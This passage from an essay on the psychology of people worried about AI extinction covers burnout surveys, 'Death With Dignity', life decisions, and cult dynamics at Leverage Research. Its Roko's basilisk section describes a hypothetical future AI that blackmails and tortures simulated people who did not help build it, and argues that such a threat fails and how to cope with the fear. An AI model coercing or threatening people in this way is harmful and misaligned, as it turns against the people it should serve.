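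The closest parallel is with climate activists. Lord, Reilly and Löffler-Stastka (2025), in *Activist Burnout Among Climate Justice Activists in Austria*, interviewed five people who had cut back or stopped their activism because of stress. All five felt that a crisis was under way and that they had no choice but to act. One, under the pseudonym Sunny, reasoned that if only 20 people are ever active, the workload can never fall. Another kept asking herself why she was the one doing the work again. AI safety workers also complain about how few of them there are.

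These are small studies of people who talked about their own burnout. They can't show how often it happens.

Research on aid workers is stronger. OpenGlobalRights' *Evidence of trauma* refers to "unsettlingly high rates" of depression and burnout in this and related work. A 2012 study by Barbara Lopes Cardozo and colleagues followed 212 international aid workers through a deployment. About 10% had symptoms of depression before they left, compared with about 20% when they came back and again three to six months later. Testing people before they left allowed the researchers to measure this change, which a single survey can't do, though roughly a quarter of the sample had dropped out by the last follow-up. Chronic stress during the deployment predicted depression and exhaustion, and people with more social support did better. These findings may not apply to people who worry about AI, since most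 of them work in offices rather than in war or disaster zones.

### Surveys of the field

The newest figures on people who work on extinction risk date from June 2026 and come from a survey by Clearer Thinking, a maker of self-improvement tools founded by Spencer Greenberg. It posted an anonymous link on the EA Forum and invited anyone who worked on high-impact problems, or used to, to describe the psychological challenges. Greenberg told 80,000 Hours that between 60 and 110 people answered, depending on the question. The response rate is unknown because nobody knows how many people saw the link.

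*Spencer Greenberg on staying sane*, a summary of that interview, reports that 68% of respondents had difficulty switching off from work, 60% had imposter syndrome (the fear of not being good enough for one's position), 59% had burnout and 56% felt guilt. Fewer felt hopeless or depressed (29%) or feared death (22%). The median respondent had six of the listed problems, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Yet very few seemed to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder.

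The sample included people who work on animal welfare and other causes. Hazell assumed that AI safety workers would look similar or worse, but had not checked. People with psychological challenges are also more likely to accept an invitation to describe them. The 59% figure is especially hard to interpret because researchers don't agree on what counts as burnout. Bianchi and Schonfeld mention a study of nearly 7,000 trainee surgeons in which the burnout rate ranged from 3% to 91%, depending on the definition.

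Older surveys of effective altruists have similar problems. *2023 EA Mental Health and Productivity Survey Results* (Jennings, Grossmann and Farkas, 2023) reports about 190 responses, with an average life satisfaction of 6.6 out of 10, compared with 7.3 for the European Union in 2018. More than a quarter of respondents had, or suspected they had, a depressive disorder, an anxiety disorder or ADHD, but 58% rated their mental health as good or better. The organizers had advertised the survey heavily to people interested in mental health, and they warned that it could not show how common anything was in the community. *2021 EA Mental Health Survey Results* reports 352 responses, with depression and anxiety the most common problems, but it was meant for people who were already struggling. In a 2018 survey of 303 people, those more involved in effective altruism had slightly better mental health,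 though the difference could easily have been due to chance.

Nobody has published a survey of AI safety workers alone with a known response rate, so there is no good estimate of how many of them are unwell. It is also unclear whether they are worse off than other ambitious young people in insecure jobs. Another of Hazell's commenters compared the 2026 figures with research on early-career academics. In a survey of 7,600 postdoctoral researchers by the journal *Nature*, 51% had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns. A meta-analysis of 15,626 PhD students estimated that 24% had clinically significant symptoms of depression. The questions differed, and the commenter had found the figures with a chatbot, but the comparison makes it hard to attribute the distress to worry about extinction in particular. The commenter thought it "flattering" to blame the importance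 of one's work when long hours and competition for status might explain the distress.

*Positive effects of EA on mental health*, a post partly by Julia Wise, also argues that one can tell a story about why most fields are bad for people. That is probably true, but a field that is typical in this way can still make people miserable.

### Death with dignity

Despair is different from burnout. An exhausted person may think the work is going well, and someone who expects everyone to die may still have plenty of energy. Despair also requires less theory than the guilt described in the previous section. A person can be distressed by the idea that an AI will kill her family without thinking about 10¹⁶ future lives.

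The best-known expression of this despair is a LessWrong post from April 1, 2022, in which Yudkowsky announced that MIRI had adopted a new strategy called "Death With Dignity". He wrote that humanity was obviously not going to solve alignment, the problem of making an advanced AI pursue the goals that people intend. Humanity would not survive, he argued, so people should help it die with slightly more dignity. The pessimism was sincere. A colleague later explained, with Yudkowsky's approval, that the joke was confined to the title and the last answer, which addressed whether the whole post was a joke.

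Yudkowsky defined "dignity" mathematically, as the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival, which many upset readers seem to have missed. If the probability of survival is p, the odds are p/(1 − p), and each doubling of the odds adds one unit of dignity. Raising the probability from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000 therefore adds about one unit, as does raising it from 50% to 67%. Yudkowsky was telling people to keep working on survival and to score themselves in a way that still showed progress when the chances were terrible. He rejected the idea that dying with dignity meant giving up.

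Maximizing the expected dignity score sometimes means choosing the worse plan. Suppose one plan is certain to give humanity a 0.5% chance of survival, and another is equally likely to turn out to give 0.1% or 1%. The second is better because its overall chance is 0.55%. But its average score equals the score of a 0.32% chance, so someone who maximizes expected dignity would choose the first plan and make extinction slightly more likely. The score may help keep up morale, but people shouldn't use it to choose between plans.

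One reader said the post had brought them to tears and asked how to live with the idea that humanity was doomed. Another found it healthy to stop having to believe that things would work out. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish accepted for the sake of argument that humanity was very likely doomed and that people should maximize the log odds of survival, but he still thought the phrase "die with dignity" was demotivating and depressing. He preferred "play to your outs", a term from card games, in which a losing player works out which cards could still win and plays as if they will come.

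A sympathetic summary, *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, defends the mindset as a remedy for paralysis. People who think nothing they do has a decent chance of success often do nothing. They might lie in bed depressed, or spend a large tech salary on short-term pleasures. But they can still try to improve the odds slightly.

This remedy has a drawback for a scrupulous reader. Hopelessness is horrible, but it at least excuses a person from trying. The dignity score removes that excuse, because doubling a tiny chance still counts for as much as it ever did, so she could end up feeling guilty as well as hopeless.

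MIRI (2024) later said in a newsletter that it had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time, but relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt the most advanced AI development for a very long time.

### Pensions, degrees and children

By 2025 journalists had started to report on people who changed their plans because of AI. That August, *Forbes* described a student who had enrolled at MIT in 2023 and then left, partly because she feared that AI would kill her before she could graduate. She took a job at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on reducing the risks of AI.

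In October 2026, TechSpot's *AI safety expert stops saving for retirement* (2026) reported on an interview with Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, whose essays on guilt came up in the previous section. He said that he had not paid into his retirement plan for a decade, but also that extinction is not inevitable and that people could still stop the race to build dangerous AI. Both he and the student stopped preparing for a long ordinary life but kept working to make one possible.

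Whether it makes sense to stop saving for retirement depends on the odds of living to spend the money. Suppose an employer adds 50 cents to every dollar a worker puts into a pension, and leave out taxes and investment growth. If she has a 10% chance of dying before she can spend it, each dollar she puts in is worth $1.35 to her on average. It is worth less than a dollar only if that chance is above one in three. The Irish Times column *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) asked whether to invest in a pension and pointed out that humanity's odds of still existing in 2030 were almost 90%.

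People with much gloomier forecasts have also argued for saving. When Annapurna (2026), in *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?*, asked LessWrong readers whether they had stopped saving or cut their working hours, the first two replies were against it. One commenter said that somebody with an 80% chance of dying within two years still needs a plan for the other 20%, because in that case they have their whole life ahead of them. The commenter had also become more careful with money because the world was about to get strange. The commenter was warning against an easy mistake, which is to treat a probable death as certain and save nothing in case of survival.

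Deciding whether to have children is harder, because a person can't put it off forever. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Greenberg for 80,000 Hours, said that some people in the field were considering delaying children or not having them at all, because the next few years might be the most important of their careers. That reason is closer to the guilt described in the previous section than to despair, though the decision looks the same from outside. Nobody has counted how many people have delayed or decided against having children because of AI, for either reason.

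### Climate change and nuclear war

Fear about the future is much better documented for climate change. In 2021, Caroline Hickman and colleagues published a survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25, a thousand in each of ten countries, including Nigeria, India, Brazil and the United States. Among respondents, 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, 56% agreed that humanity is doomed, and 39% were hesitant to have children. More than 45% said their feelings about climate change harmed their daily lives.

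These numbers are far larger than anything from the AI safety field, and the sample was much better. It was still an online panel, though, and respondents could agree that humanity is doomed with little effort. Most of those who agreed presumably went on studying and working. Respondents who thought their government was failing to act also tended to be more distressed, which suggests that the danger itself was only part of what upset them.

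In annual surveys of American high school seniors, the share who often worried about nuclear war rose from about 7% in 1976 to about 31% in 1982. By then roughly a third agreed that nuclear or biological annihilation would probably be the fate of all mankind within their lifetimes. Those students are now in their sixties. Their lives show that a large part of a generation can expect the end of the world and still grow up, find jobs and have children. They don't show that the worry was mistaken, since a nuclear war might have left no one alive to confirm it.

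A Finnish study followed teenagers for five years and found that those who had often feared nuclear war had about twice the odds of having a common mental disorder in young adulthood. The fear may have contributed to the disorders, or anxious teenagers may have been more likely to fear a war.

### How afraid to be

Rodriguez told Greenberg that she worries about many everyday problems more than they deserve, but that these problems are exceptionally big and probably deserve more worry than they get. She asked how much anxiety would be the right amount.

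He asked Rodriguez what her fear was for, rather than trying to talk her out of believing in the danger. Therapists often ask anxious clients to consider the evidence for their fears, but people in this field usually have considered it and still think the situation is bad. Fear prepares the body for drastic action over a short time, and staying in that state for years damages a person's health and judgment. He suggested imagining a dial that sets how much fear one feels. Rodriguez said she would turn hers far down, but not to zero.

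Philosophers make a similar distinction between whether an emotion fits its object and whether it is good to feel it. Grief fits a death, but most mourners grieve less after ten years, even though the death is no less bad. Fear also cannot be proportionate to extinction, because human fear has an upper limit that a single car crash can reach. So a calm person may still fully understand the danger.

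EA Forum users have disagreed about how to discuss existential risk. One user, tcelferact, complained that titles such as "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky" were very hard to take and made them use the forum less. They didn't want realistic assessments censored, but suggested that writers ask themselves what they want readers to do. They found Yudkowsky's letter to *Time* magazine harrowing but thought it passed this test because it called for particular policies. One commenter replied that knowing the truth matters more than the emotional climate. Another, Geoffrey Miller, argued that despair makes people passive and that outrage would be more useful, though he admitted that outrage can lead to violence.

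The two sides disagree less than it seems. If a writer thinks humanity has a 10% chance of surviving, readers are better off knowing that, even if it upsets them, but they need to learn it only once. Greenberg points out that most alarming updates reveal no new danger and only renew the fear, and that constant checking teaches people that they are safe only while they keep watch. Such updates can therefore be unnecessary even when they are accurate. How much harm they do is mostly guesswork, because the evidence consists of individual reactions like those to Yudkowsky's post.

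### Whether action helps

People in these movements often say that the cure for despair is to do something. Some respondents to the 2026 survey said that starting concrete work had reduced their anxiety. Psychologists have found a similar pattern with climate change. In a 2022 study of 284 American students by Sarah Schwartz and colleagues, those with more climate anxiety tended to have more symptoms of depression. The link was weaker among students who took collective action, such as joining a campaign. Individual action, such as recycling, made no clear difference.

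The researchers surveyed everyone only once, so it isn't clear what caused what. Joining a group may protect people from depression, but depressed people may also be less likely to join one. Similarly, survey respondents who say work helped them are people who found work and were still interested enough to answer.

Work meant to relieve the fear can also be a daily reminder of it. Hazel, one of the Austrian activists, had managed to keep the worst facts out of mind before joining the movement. Hazel joined feeling optimistic, but then had to deal with the climate crisis every day. Therapists told Rodriguez that some clients similarly start out excited to have found an important problem, then settle into a low-level state of emergency that doesn't end.

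## Fear of punishment by a future AI: Roko's basilisk

Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment in which a future artificial intelligence punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help create it. A LessWrong user called Roko published it in July 2010. It is the best-known example of acausal extortion, a supposed threat from an agent one cannot interact with. Such a threat works only if one reasons about it and gives in. Readers named Roko's argument after the basilisk of legend, which kills with a glance, because merely learning of the argument was supposed to make a person a target.

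Someone who fears the basilisk thinks that an AI may single them out, and that they brought this on themselves by reading a blog post. The fears in the previous section, by contrast, are of something that would happen to everybody.

### July 2010

Others had discussed similar ideas before Roko. According to *Roko's basilisk*, a hostile but detailed history on RationalWiki, Stuart Armstrong had introduced the concept of "acausal blackmail" in a post that March. By July, people at the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, were discussing something like the basilisk. On July 22 Roko, an intern there, posted an essay on how a good altruist could give the institute everything without feeling guilty about neglecting loved ones. Some donors' partners had threatened to leave them over the money.

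The next day he posted a sequel about the kind of AI the institute then hoped to build, one that would work out what humanity would want on reflection and pursue it. Roko suggested that this AI might have committed itself to punishing everyone who had known about existential risk and given less than 100% of their disposable income to reduce it. Fear of punishment would make people give more, so the AI would arrive sooner and save more lives. He thought people who followed this reasoning were especially likely targets, since the threat could influence them.

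Roko's own plan for avoiding punishment was to buy a lottery ticket. On one interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome happens in some branch of reality, so some version of the buyer wins. Roko thought that if the buyer had firmly promised the winnings to AI research, the AI might count the promise as a full contribution. When a commenter asked whether he was actually doing this, he answered "sure".

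Roko meant the post as a reason not to build that kind of AI, though many retellings present it as an appeal for donations. When a commenter said that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to the institute's gates, Roko replied that he was on the mob's side.

Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, called Roko an idiot and wrote part of his reply in capitals. He told readers not to think in sufficient detail about superintelligences that might blackmail them, because only this could give a superintelligence a motive to carry out its threat. He doubted that anyone, possibly including himself, knew enough detail for this to happen. About four hours after the post appeared, he deleted it along with its comments. *dont read this post* (Singler, 2016) quotes his notice, which said that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". He banned the topic until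 October 2015.

### Who was harmed

The story about nightmares comes from one sentence by Roko, who wrote that a person at the institute had worried about the idea "to the point of having terrible nightmares" and wished to remain anonymous. Yudkowsky quoted the sentence at the top of his reply, and some later readers mistook it for Yudkowsky's own testimony. The nightmares came before the post, so they are evidence that the idea could frighten someone, but not that the post did.

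The claim that readers were harmed comes from Yudkowsky's notice. He didn't say how many were affected or describe any symptoms. RationalWiki's editors, a more independent source, say they wrote their article because distressed LessWrong readers, who could not discuss the subject there, were emailing them for help. They don't say how many people emailed, or that any of them had a breakdown.

Roko left the site and deleted everything he had written there. He came back a few months later to say that he wished he had "never learned about any of these ideas", or seen the link that first got him thinking about the subject. This is the best first-hand testimony from the original affair, but it is ambiguous. He wrote of "potential self-harm" and put its probability at around 1 in 500, which sounds more like a belief that he had exposed himself to a real danger than a description of an illness. Yudkowsky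 had also just humiliated him in front of his community. By 2020, Roko was comparing his argument to Pascal's wager and rejecting both for the same reason.

The best figures come from a 2016 survey of people in and around the LessWrong community. About 21% of 1,606 respondents had felt some anxiety about the basilisk, and more than half of those said it was only because they worried about everything. Of the 1,518 who answered a question about the longest time they had spent worrying about it, 804 had worried at all. For 711 of them, the longest spell was an hour or less, and for 13 it was a month or more. Respondents with anxiety disorders or OCD were much more likely to have felt anxious. The sample was self-selected, and people frightened enough to leave the community would probably have missed the survey. Still, the idea seems to make many people uneasy for a few minutes and trouble a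 few of them for months or years.

### The argument

Roko wrote for readers who already accepted a good deal of theory. His argument needs at least five premises:

1. Someone will build an AI of almost unlimited power.
2. The AI will wish that it had existed sooner. A benevolent AI would have this wish because roughly 150,000 people die every day that it isn't there to save them.
3. The AI will reason acausally, and so will choose its policies partly for their effect on people in the past who predicted them.
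4. Some people alive today can predict its policy well enough for the policy to affect what they do.
5. The AI can punish those people. If they have died, it can make simulated copies of them, and they should care about a copy's pain as much as their own.

If all this is true, the AI has a reason to punish people who understood the threat and refused to help, but not people who never heard of the threat, since it could not have influenced them.

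Someone who gave each premise an independent 50% chance would put the overall probability at about 3%, which is still too high to reassure a person who fears torture. It is more useful to ask whether the AI would gain anything by punishing people.

LessWrong's history of the affair describes a case in which a threat like this might work. An agent, Alice, must choose whether to leave a large sum of money for another agent, Bob, who will not exist until after she has chosen. Bob is programmed to do things Alice likes if she leaves the money and things she dislikes if she doesn't. Alice has read Bob's source code and is certain that he will exist, so she has a reason to leave him the money.

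### What the AI would gain

By the time a real AI could punish someone, that person would already have either helped create it or not. Punishing them would use up resources and could not change what they did, so an AI that followed causal decision theory would have no reason to punish them. The basilisk therefore has to be an AI that takes into account how people in the past predicted its behavior.

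Suppose that a woman's help is worth B to the AI and that punishing her would cost it c. Let p be the probability that she helps if the AI really does punish people who refuse, and q the probability that she helps if it never punishes anyone. Compared with never punishing, a policy of punishing refusers gains the AI

(p − q)B − (1 − p)c.

If she disregards threats, she behaves the same way whatever the AI's policy is, so p equals q. The first term is then zero, and the AI only loses by punishing her.

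The same is true if she is terrified. Suppose her help is worth 100 units to the AI, punishing her uses up 1 unit, and there is a 30% chance that fear will make her help. Her fear comes from a blog post, so she would be just as afraid if the future AI were harmless. A harmless AI and one that carries out the threat can therefore each expect 30 units of help from her. The one that carries out the threat ends up with 29.3 on average, because there is a 70% chance that she doesn't help and it uses 1 unit to punish her. Yudkowsky made this point in 2014, arguing that an AI that hoped to gain from such a threat would want people to believe in it, but would then prefer not to use any resources to carry it out.

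Punishing people therefore benefits the AI only if the target can tell an AI that will follow through from one that is bluffing, and decides accordingly. Alice can do this because she has read Bob's code, but people today have no comparable knowledge of a machine that nobody has designed yet. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to set themselves up for this kind of blackmail, even if they tried.

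It is also unclear what a future AI would punish people for. Someone who gives money to hasten one AI may delay another, which might punish her for it. It is just as easy to imagine an AI that punishes people for giving in to threats. This objection, which persuaded Roko, is also the standard objection to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite and believing requires little. Pascal considered only one God, and a different one might punish people who believed for the sake of the reward.

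### Replies from worried readers

An anonymous LessWrong user asked for one clear reason not to worry, argued with nearly everyone who offered one, and then wrote a long review of all the objections. Several of the user's replies deserve an answer.

The user argued that one doesn't need to model a whole superintelligence, because most of its mind has no bearing on whether it tortures anyone. The case for punishing people is short, and a human can follow it as well as an AI can. But an AI could follow the whole case, know that humans had too, and still not act on it. The user answered that if the AI can discard the conclusion, the human was wrong to predict punishment. That is correct, but it is the same as the original objection, because the human can't know whether her prediction was wrong.

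Another reply is that the imaginary AIs don't cancel out, because people expect to build a superintelligence, and one that wants to exist seems more likely than one that punishes its own helpers. This is a fair criticism of the comparison with Pascal's wager, where the possible gods are equally unobservable. But it doesn't affect the calculation above, which would hold even if only one AI were possible.

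The hardest reply to answer is that even a tiny effect could justify the punishment. A superintelligence might need very few resources to simulate punishing one person. If those resources are worth a trillionth of her help, the policy is worthwhile as long as the threat raises the probability that she helps by more than about one part in a trillion. Nobody can rule out an effect that small, but nobody can show that the threat makes her more likely to help at all. Threats make some people more stubborn, and a person who gives in to one threat becomes a better target for others. The effect also depends partly on her, and it is zero if she doesn't let threats decide what she does.

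Some readers fear that they are too late to take this advice because they have already thought about the basilisk in detail. Under the acausal theories, however, an agent should keep refusing even after a threat has arrived, as described in the first section. Wolfgang Schwarz disagrees, but in his example the blackmailer certainly exists and paying a dollar will certainly stop them, and neither is certain with the basilisk.

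The general theory of threats is unfinished. According to LessWrong, nobody has proved that any of the acausal theories gives in to blackmail, or formally defined a situation in which agents are safe from it. Even the rule "never give in" is hard to apply, because the line between a threat and a hard bargain is blurry. If two people are dividing $10 and one demands $6 or nobody gets anything, Yudkowsky would accept slightly less than five times out of six, so that the demand earns a little less on average than the fair share of $5. He expects some version of this to work in general but has not shown that it does.

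One commenter agrees that humans are probably safe but worries that, once advanced AI exists, two superintelligences might know enough about each other for threats between them to work. That is a serious problem for people who design AI, but it is not a reason for anyone to send money to a laboratory out of fear.

### Why the answers don't calm people

A LessWrong moderator says that about once a month, a new user turns up worried about the basilisk or something like it. People used to reply with explanations, but the user would then raise an edge case the explanation hadn't specifically covered. The moderator came to think that no amount of explanation would satisfy these users, because each still wondered whether they had misunderstood something and were still vulnerable.

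This closely resembles reassurance seeking in OCD, and the basilisk is especially likely to encourage it. The people described earlier with thought-action fusion feel that thinking of a disaster makes it more likely, and a therapist can tell them that it doesn't. In the basilisk argument, though, thinking about the AI creates the danger, and Yudkowsky's first reply seemed to confirm this. A person who tries to check whether she has thought about the AI in too much detail has to think about it again.

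One user, commenting under the moderator's post, described ten months of this fear. The user worried mainly about having thought about the basilisk in too much detail, and several days of reading different pages, including that post, had left them feeling stuck. A passage the moderator had included to calm people made the subject "a bit more scary" for this user.

Incomplete answers encourage this kind of doubt. When Yudkowsky explained in 2014 why the basilisk fails, he said there were other obstacles he would not discuss, in case somebody found a way around them. That precaution is reasonable if the danger might be real, but the anonymous reviewer of objections wondered whether these other arguments existed or Yudkowsky was only trying to be reassuring. The reviewer also noted that LessWrong users agree that the threat fails but not on why. Their disagreement is weaker evidence for the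 threat than it sounds, because an argument can fail for several reasons at once, but an anxious reader can treat each reason as a separate thing to check. With torture at stake, the reviewer thought that even a 0.1% chance was too much to ignore, and concluded that a rational person in this position might try to speed up AI development, in which case the fear could have affected other people too.

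### An old fear in new terms

RationalWiki's editors suggest reading "God" for "artificial intelligence" and "prayer" for "acausal trade". Beth Singler, an anthropologist who studies religion and AI, makes the comparison more carefully in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2017). She treats the affair as an example of implicit religion, meaning religious patterns in a setting its members consider secular. LessWrong's members aimed to perfect human reason and tended to look down on religion, yet some worried about an all-powerful being that would judge them after death. In The Last Word on Nothing's *Redux*, she says she finds it interesting that an explicitly secular community did this.

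Singler said in advance that she would not debate whether the argument was valid. The resemblance can't settle that, but it is more useful for understanding the fear. Scrupulous Christians have long worried that a stray thought might be an unforgivable sin, and that worrying about it too little is a further sin. But their churches have doctrines of forgiveness, and a priest or pastor can tell them with authority that God does not damn people for intrusive thoughts. A frightened LessWrong reader has no such doctrine to turn to, and in 2010 the person with the most authority on the basilisk had forbidden anyone to discuss it.

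### What might help

The moderator's main advice is to stop trying to understand the problem thoroughly, arguing that thinking about acausal extortion is dangerous if the risk is real and worrying about it is a waste of time if it isn't. The moderator suggests finding something else interesting to think about or going outside, and also recommends sleep, exercise, friends and, if the thoughts are persistent and intrusive, a psychiatrist or therapist. The moderator guesses that depression or anxiety needing medical attention plays a part in more than 30% of cases lasting over a month. The moderator admits to never having seen anyone go from very worried to not worried, and calls all of these suggestions first guesses.

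Leaving the argument unfinished fits what clinicians know about OCD. It is a form of response prevention, the half of the standard treatment in which patients resist their compulsions. The trials of that treatment didn't test it on fear of a future AI, but the fear keeps itself going in a way similar enough to OCD that the approach is sensible to try.

Trying not to think about the basilisk is less promising than exposure treatment. In a 1987 experiment by the psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues, students who tried not to think of a white bear kept thinking of it. In exposure treatment, the patient lets the thought "an AI might punish me" come, and then doesn't look up a rebuttal, review old reasoning or ask a friend. Rereading even a good rebuttal can become a compulsion.

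The moderator also suggests that people who can't drop the subject might read about how a whole society of distant superintelligences could settle on norms. A curious reader may well find this absorbing, but it gives a compulsive reader more material to check, as happened to the user who found the passage scarier. Talking to a friend every night carries a similar risk, though one good conversation probably helps a great deal. RationalWiki's editors suggest spending time with people who don't discuss LessWrong's ideas and finding a therapist who has treated scrupulosity.

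One commenter objected that advice about feelings doesn't answer an argument. The moderator partly agreed, and found it hard to say how someone can tell an irrational fixation from a rational response to something frightening. The moderator thinks AI has at least a moderate chance of killing everyone this century, and wants people to think that through and perhaps grieve. To a newcomer, fear of extinction and fear of the basilisk can look equally bewildering. One difference is that people can work to prevent extinction, while nobody can name anything that would reliably appease an unknown AI. Another is that a frightened person usually responds to a good answer by raising an exception and returning to the same question, while a curious person moves on to a new one.

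The length of the answer may matter too. In 2015, a reader of a LessWrong post about the affair asked, "So do I have to worry or not? I'm very confused", and the reply was "No".

### The ban

Yudkowsky later said he had never thought Roko's version was right, and he put the probability of a benevolent AI torturing people for not helping it at about zero. But he was afraid somebody might repair the argument. He saw the post as close to a large class of ideas that could harm people who understood them and could not benefit anyone, so he saw no reason to leave it up. He was also shocked that Roko had published the idea despite believing it might endanger readers.

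Deleting discussion is a defensible way to treat an information hazard, a risk that comes from spreading true information or an idea. If an idea has no use, even a small chance of harm is a reason not to spread it. Containing an idea means saying as little as possible about it, but Yudkowsky also wanted to spare people nightmares, and a frightened reader needs a calm answer that is easy to find. The deleted threads were full of counterarguments, and moderators removed new discussions for years, so people who already knew the idea lost access to most of the reasons to doubt it.

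The ban didn't stop the idea from spreading either. The angry reply and the deletion made the idea far more interesting than the post alone had. One user protested the censorship by threatening to make a catastrophe slightly more likely each time a moderator deleted a post. Other websites explained the idea to the public, often wrongly, while LessWrong's members could not correct them on their own forum. In 2014, *Slate* called it "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". In the 2016 survey, only 20% of those who said where they had read the argument named Roko's post, and almost as many named RationalWiki.

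The ban may have spared some people in the first few days, though nobody can count them. According to RationalWiki, LessWrong users usually voted down odd posts like this one and forgot about them, so silence would probably have worked better. Failing that, Yudkowsky could have removed the post calmly and posted a short explanation of why the threat fails. He has since said he "very foolishly yelled" at Roko and called removing the post "a huge mistake".

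LessWrong published a page about the basilisk when it lifted the ban, but by then people already associated the story with the site's founder, Yudkowsky. In *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*, a blogger cites the basilisk and the ban to discredit him as an author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the danger of extinction from AI.

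## How small groups become closed and demanding

Most of the people described so far suffered alone, or among friends who told them to rest. A few joined small groups whose members shared their sense of mission and were also their colleagues, housemates and amateur therapists. A high-demand group is one that claims most of its members' time, loyalty and private life. Researchers have studied such groups since the 1950s and still disagree about what holds them together.

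### Thought reform, bounded choice and strict churches

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed 25 Westerners and 15 Chinese people who had gone through "thought reform", the Chinese Communist program of confession and re-education. In a 1961 book he listed eight features of an environment that remakes people in this way. In plain words, they are:

- Milieu control: the group limits what members hear and whom they talk to, until they also censor their own thoughts.
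- Mystical manipulation: leaders arrange experiences that seem spontaneous, and members take them as signs of a higher purpose.
- The demand for purity: everything is either pure or corrupt, and no member is ever pure enough.
- The cult of confession: members must keep revealing their faults, and the group can use what they reveal.
- Sacred science: the doctrine is beyond moral question and also supposed to be scientifically exact.
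- Loaded language: stock phrases settle hard questions before anyone has thought about them.
- Doctrine over person: if a member's experience contradicts the doctrine, the experience must be wrong.
- The dispensing of existence: the group decides whose lives count, and outsiders' lives may not.

Many of Lifton's subjects had been prisoners, but the groups in this section locked nobody in, so an account of them has to explain why people stayed.

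The sociologist Janja Lalich spent about ten years in a Marxist group in California that controlled most aspects of its members' lives. Her 2004 book *Bounded Choice* compared it with Heaven's Gate, a religious group whose members killed themselves in 1997. In both she found a charismatic leader, a belief that promised total transformation, formal rules and constant pressure from other members. Once these reinforce one another, she argued, members still reason and choose, but only among the options their belief allows. Someone convinced that her group alone can save the world will see leaving as abandoning the world. The same reasoning can make an evening off hard to justify, but in a group, other people also influence how much seems to be at stake.

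The economist Laurence Iannaccone explained in the early 1990s why churches with odd and burdensome rules often thrive. What a congregation can offer depends on how much its members put in, so half-hearted members weaken it for everyone else. Suppose that each member's weekly benefit equals the average number of hours that members contribute. Five committed members give 10 hours each and five half-hearted members give 2, so everyone gets 6. The half-hearted members could get only 4 by doing something else, so they stay. The group then requires everyone to shave their heads, which has no use in itself. This lowers the benefit by 3 for committed members, who seldom go anywhere else, and by 7 for half-hearted members, who have jobs and friends outside. The half-hearted members leave, and the average contribution rises to 10. After subtracting 3 for the shaved heads, the committed members get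 7, up from 6.

Iannaccone's account doesn't assume that anyone is manipulating the members, and it explains why people sincerely describe a demanding group as the best they ever belonged to. He also thought that a group could drive everyone away by demanding too much. But the example leaves out that, after several years, a committed member may have lost the outside friends and job prospects that would have made it possible to leave.

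Too few people joined the Unification Church (the "Moonies") to support a cruder explanation popular in the 1970s, that it recruited through irresistible brainwashing. Parents and newspapers claimed that the church could capture a young person in a weekend. Eileen Barker, a British sociologist, followed more than a thousand people who attended its residential workshops in the London area in 1979. Although they had already agreed to spend a weekend with the group, about 90% had no further involvement. About 8% joined for more than a week, and fewer than 4% were still full-time members two years later.

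Barker's figures are strong evidence about recruitment but weaker evidence about the few who stayed. The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki wanted to keep the word "brainwashing", but he accepted that groups rarely recruit strangers by brainwashing them. He used the word for what happens to committed members, for whom leaving can come to feel unbearable. With the word used in this narrower sense, his view is compatible with Barker's.

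Former members and journalists often use a checklist called the BITE model, by Steven Hassan, a counselor who had belonged to the Unification Church. The letters stand for control of behavior, information, thought and emotion, and each heading covers many practices. The list helps people describe a bad experience, but the evidence that it can identify harmful groups is weak. The main attempt to validate it is Hassan's own doctoral research from 2020. No agreed score separates harmful groups from strict ones, and a monastery or an army training camp would match many items.

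Leverage Research, the best-documented group in this section, shows another limit of checklists. Its staff worried about becoming a cult and repeatedly watched a video called "How to Start a Cult" to help avoid it.

### Leverage Research

Geoff Anders founded Leverage in 2011, around the time he was finishing a doctorate in philosophy. The fullest history is Lydia Laurenson's *The Inside Story Of Leverage Research 1.0* (2026). She hired professional fact-checkers, and many former staff spoke to her on the record. She discloses in *The Story Behind 'The Inside Story Of Leverage Research 1.0'* that she is friends with several of them and has done a little paid work for two. She also shares some of their spiritual beliefs, so her account is more reliable on what happened and how it felt than on whether any of it was supernatural.

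Anders had planned his life as a diagram of about ten boxes. The first was "Answer all philosophical questions" and the last was "Improve the world as much as possible". He told an early funder, the software billionaire Jaan Tallinn, that the world's worst problems persisted mainly because people understood too little about human behavior. He also showed Tallinn a spreadsheet recording more than a hundred hours of work a week. Tallinn gave $100,000, and the investor Peter Thiel later gave several times as much.

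Leverage was part of early effective altruism and hosted the movement's first community conference in its house in 2013. But fear of AI did not drive its work. Most of the staff decided early that nobody could work on AI safely, and they pursued other projects, from a theory of how great founders build institutions to a startup. One early employee used to tell recruits that at Leverage you could "work on whatever you want". Someone with that freedom had an enormous mission and very little to measure progress against.

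Nearly everyone worked on improving themselves. Anders had devised Connection Theory, which holds that people's beliefs and actions all serve a few basic goals. In "charting", a person drew boxes and arrows to connect a problem to the beliefs behind it, then tried to change those beliefs. One man traced his unease around strangers to ideas about who counts as creepy, talked them through with a colleague, and felt waves of relief. A woman with severe headaches since childhood charted her beliefs about a nerve in her head. Eight years later, she told Laurenson that she no longer lost days to the pain.

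Results like these persuaded staff that they could do without ordinary scientific controls. Anders asked Tyler Alterman, the altruist whose collapse came up earlier, to imagine a pill that makes you float for five minutes each time you take it. You wouldn't need a randomized trial to know that it worked, because people never levitate otherwise. But anxiety and headaches come and go without treatment, and they respond to hope and attention, so researchers need a comparison group to tell whether a treatment for them works.

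The theory could also harm people by being too simple. Brennan, who interviewed people from Leverage and other troubled groups, describes "belief reporting", in which someone resolved to tell the truth and then said what they "really" believed. A person briefly annoyed with a partner might report not loving them, take the report as a discovery, and end the relationship.

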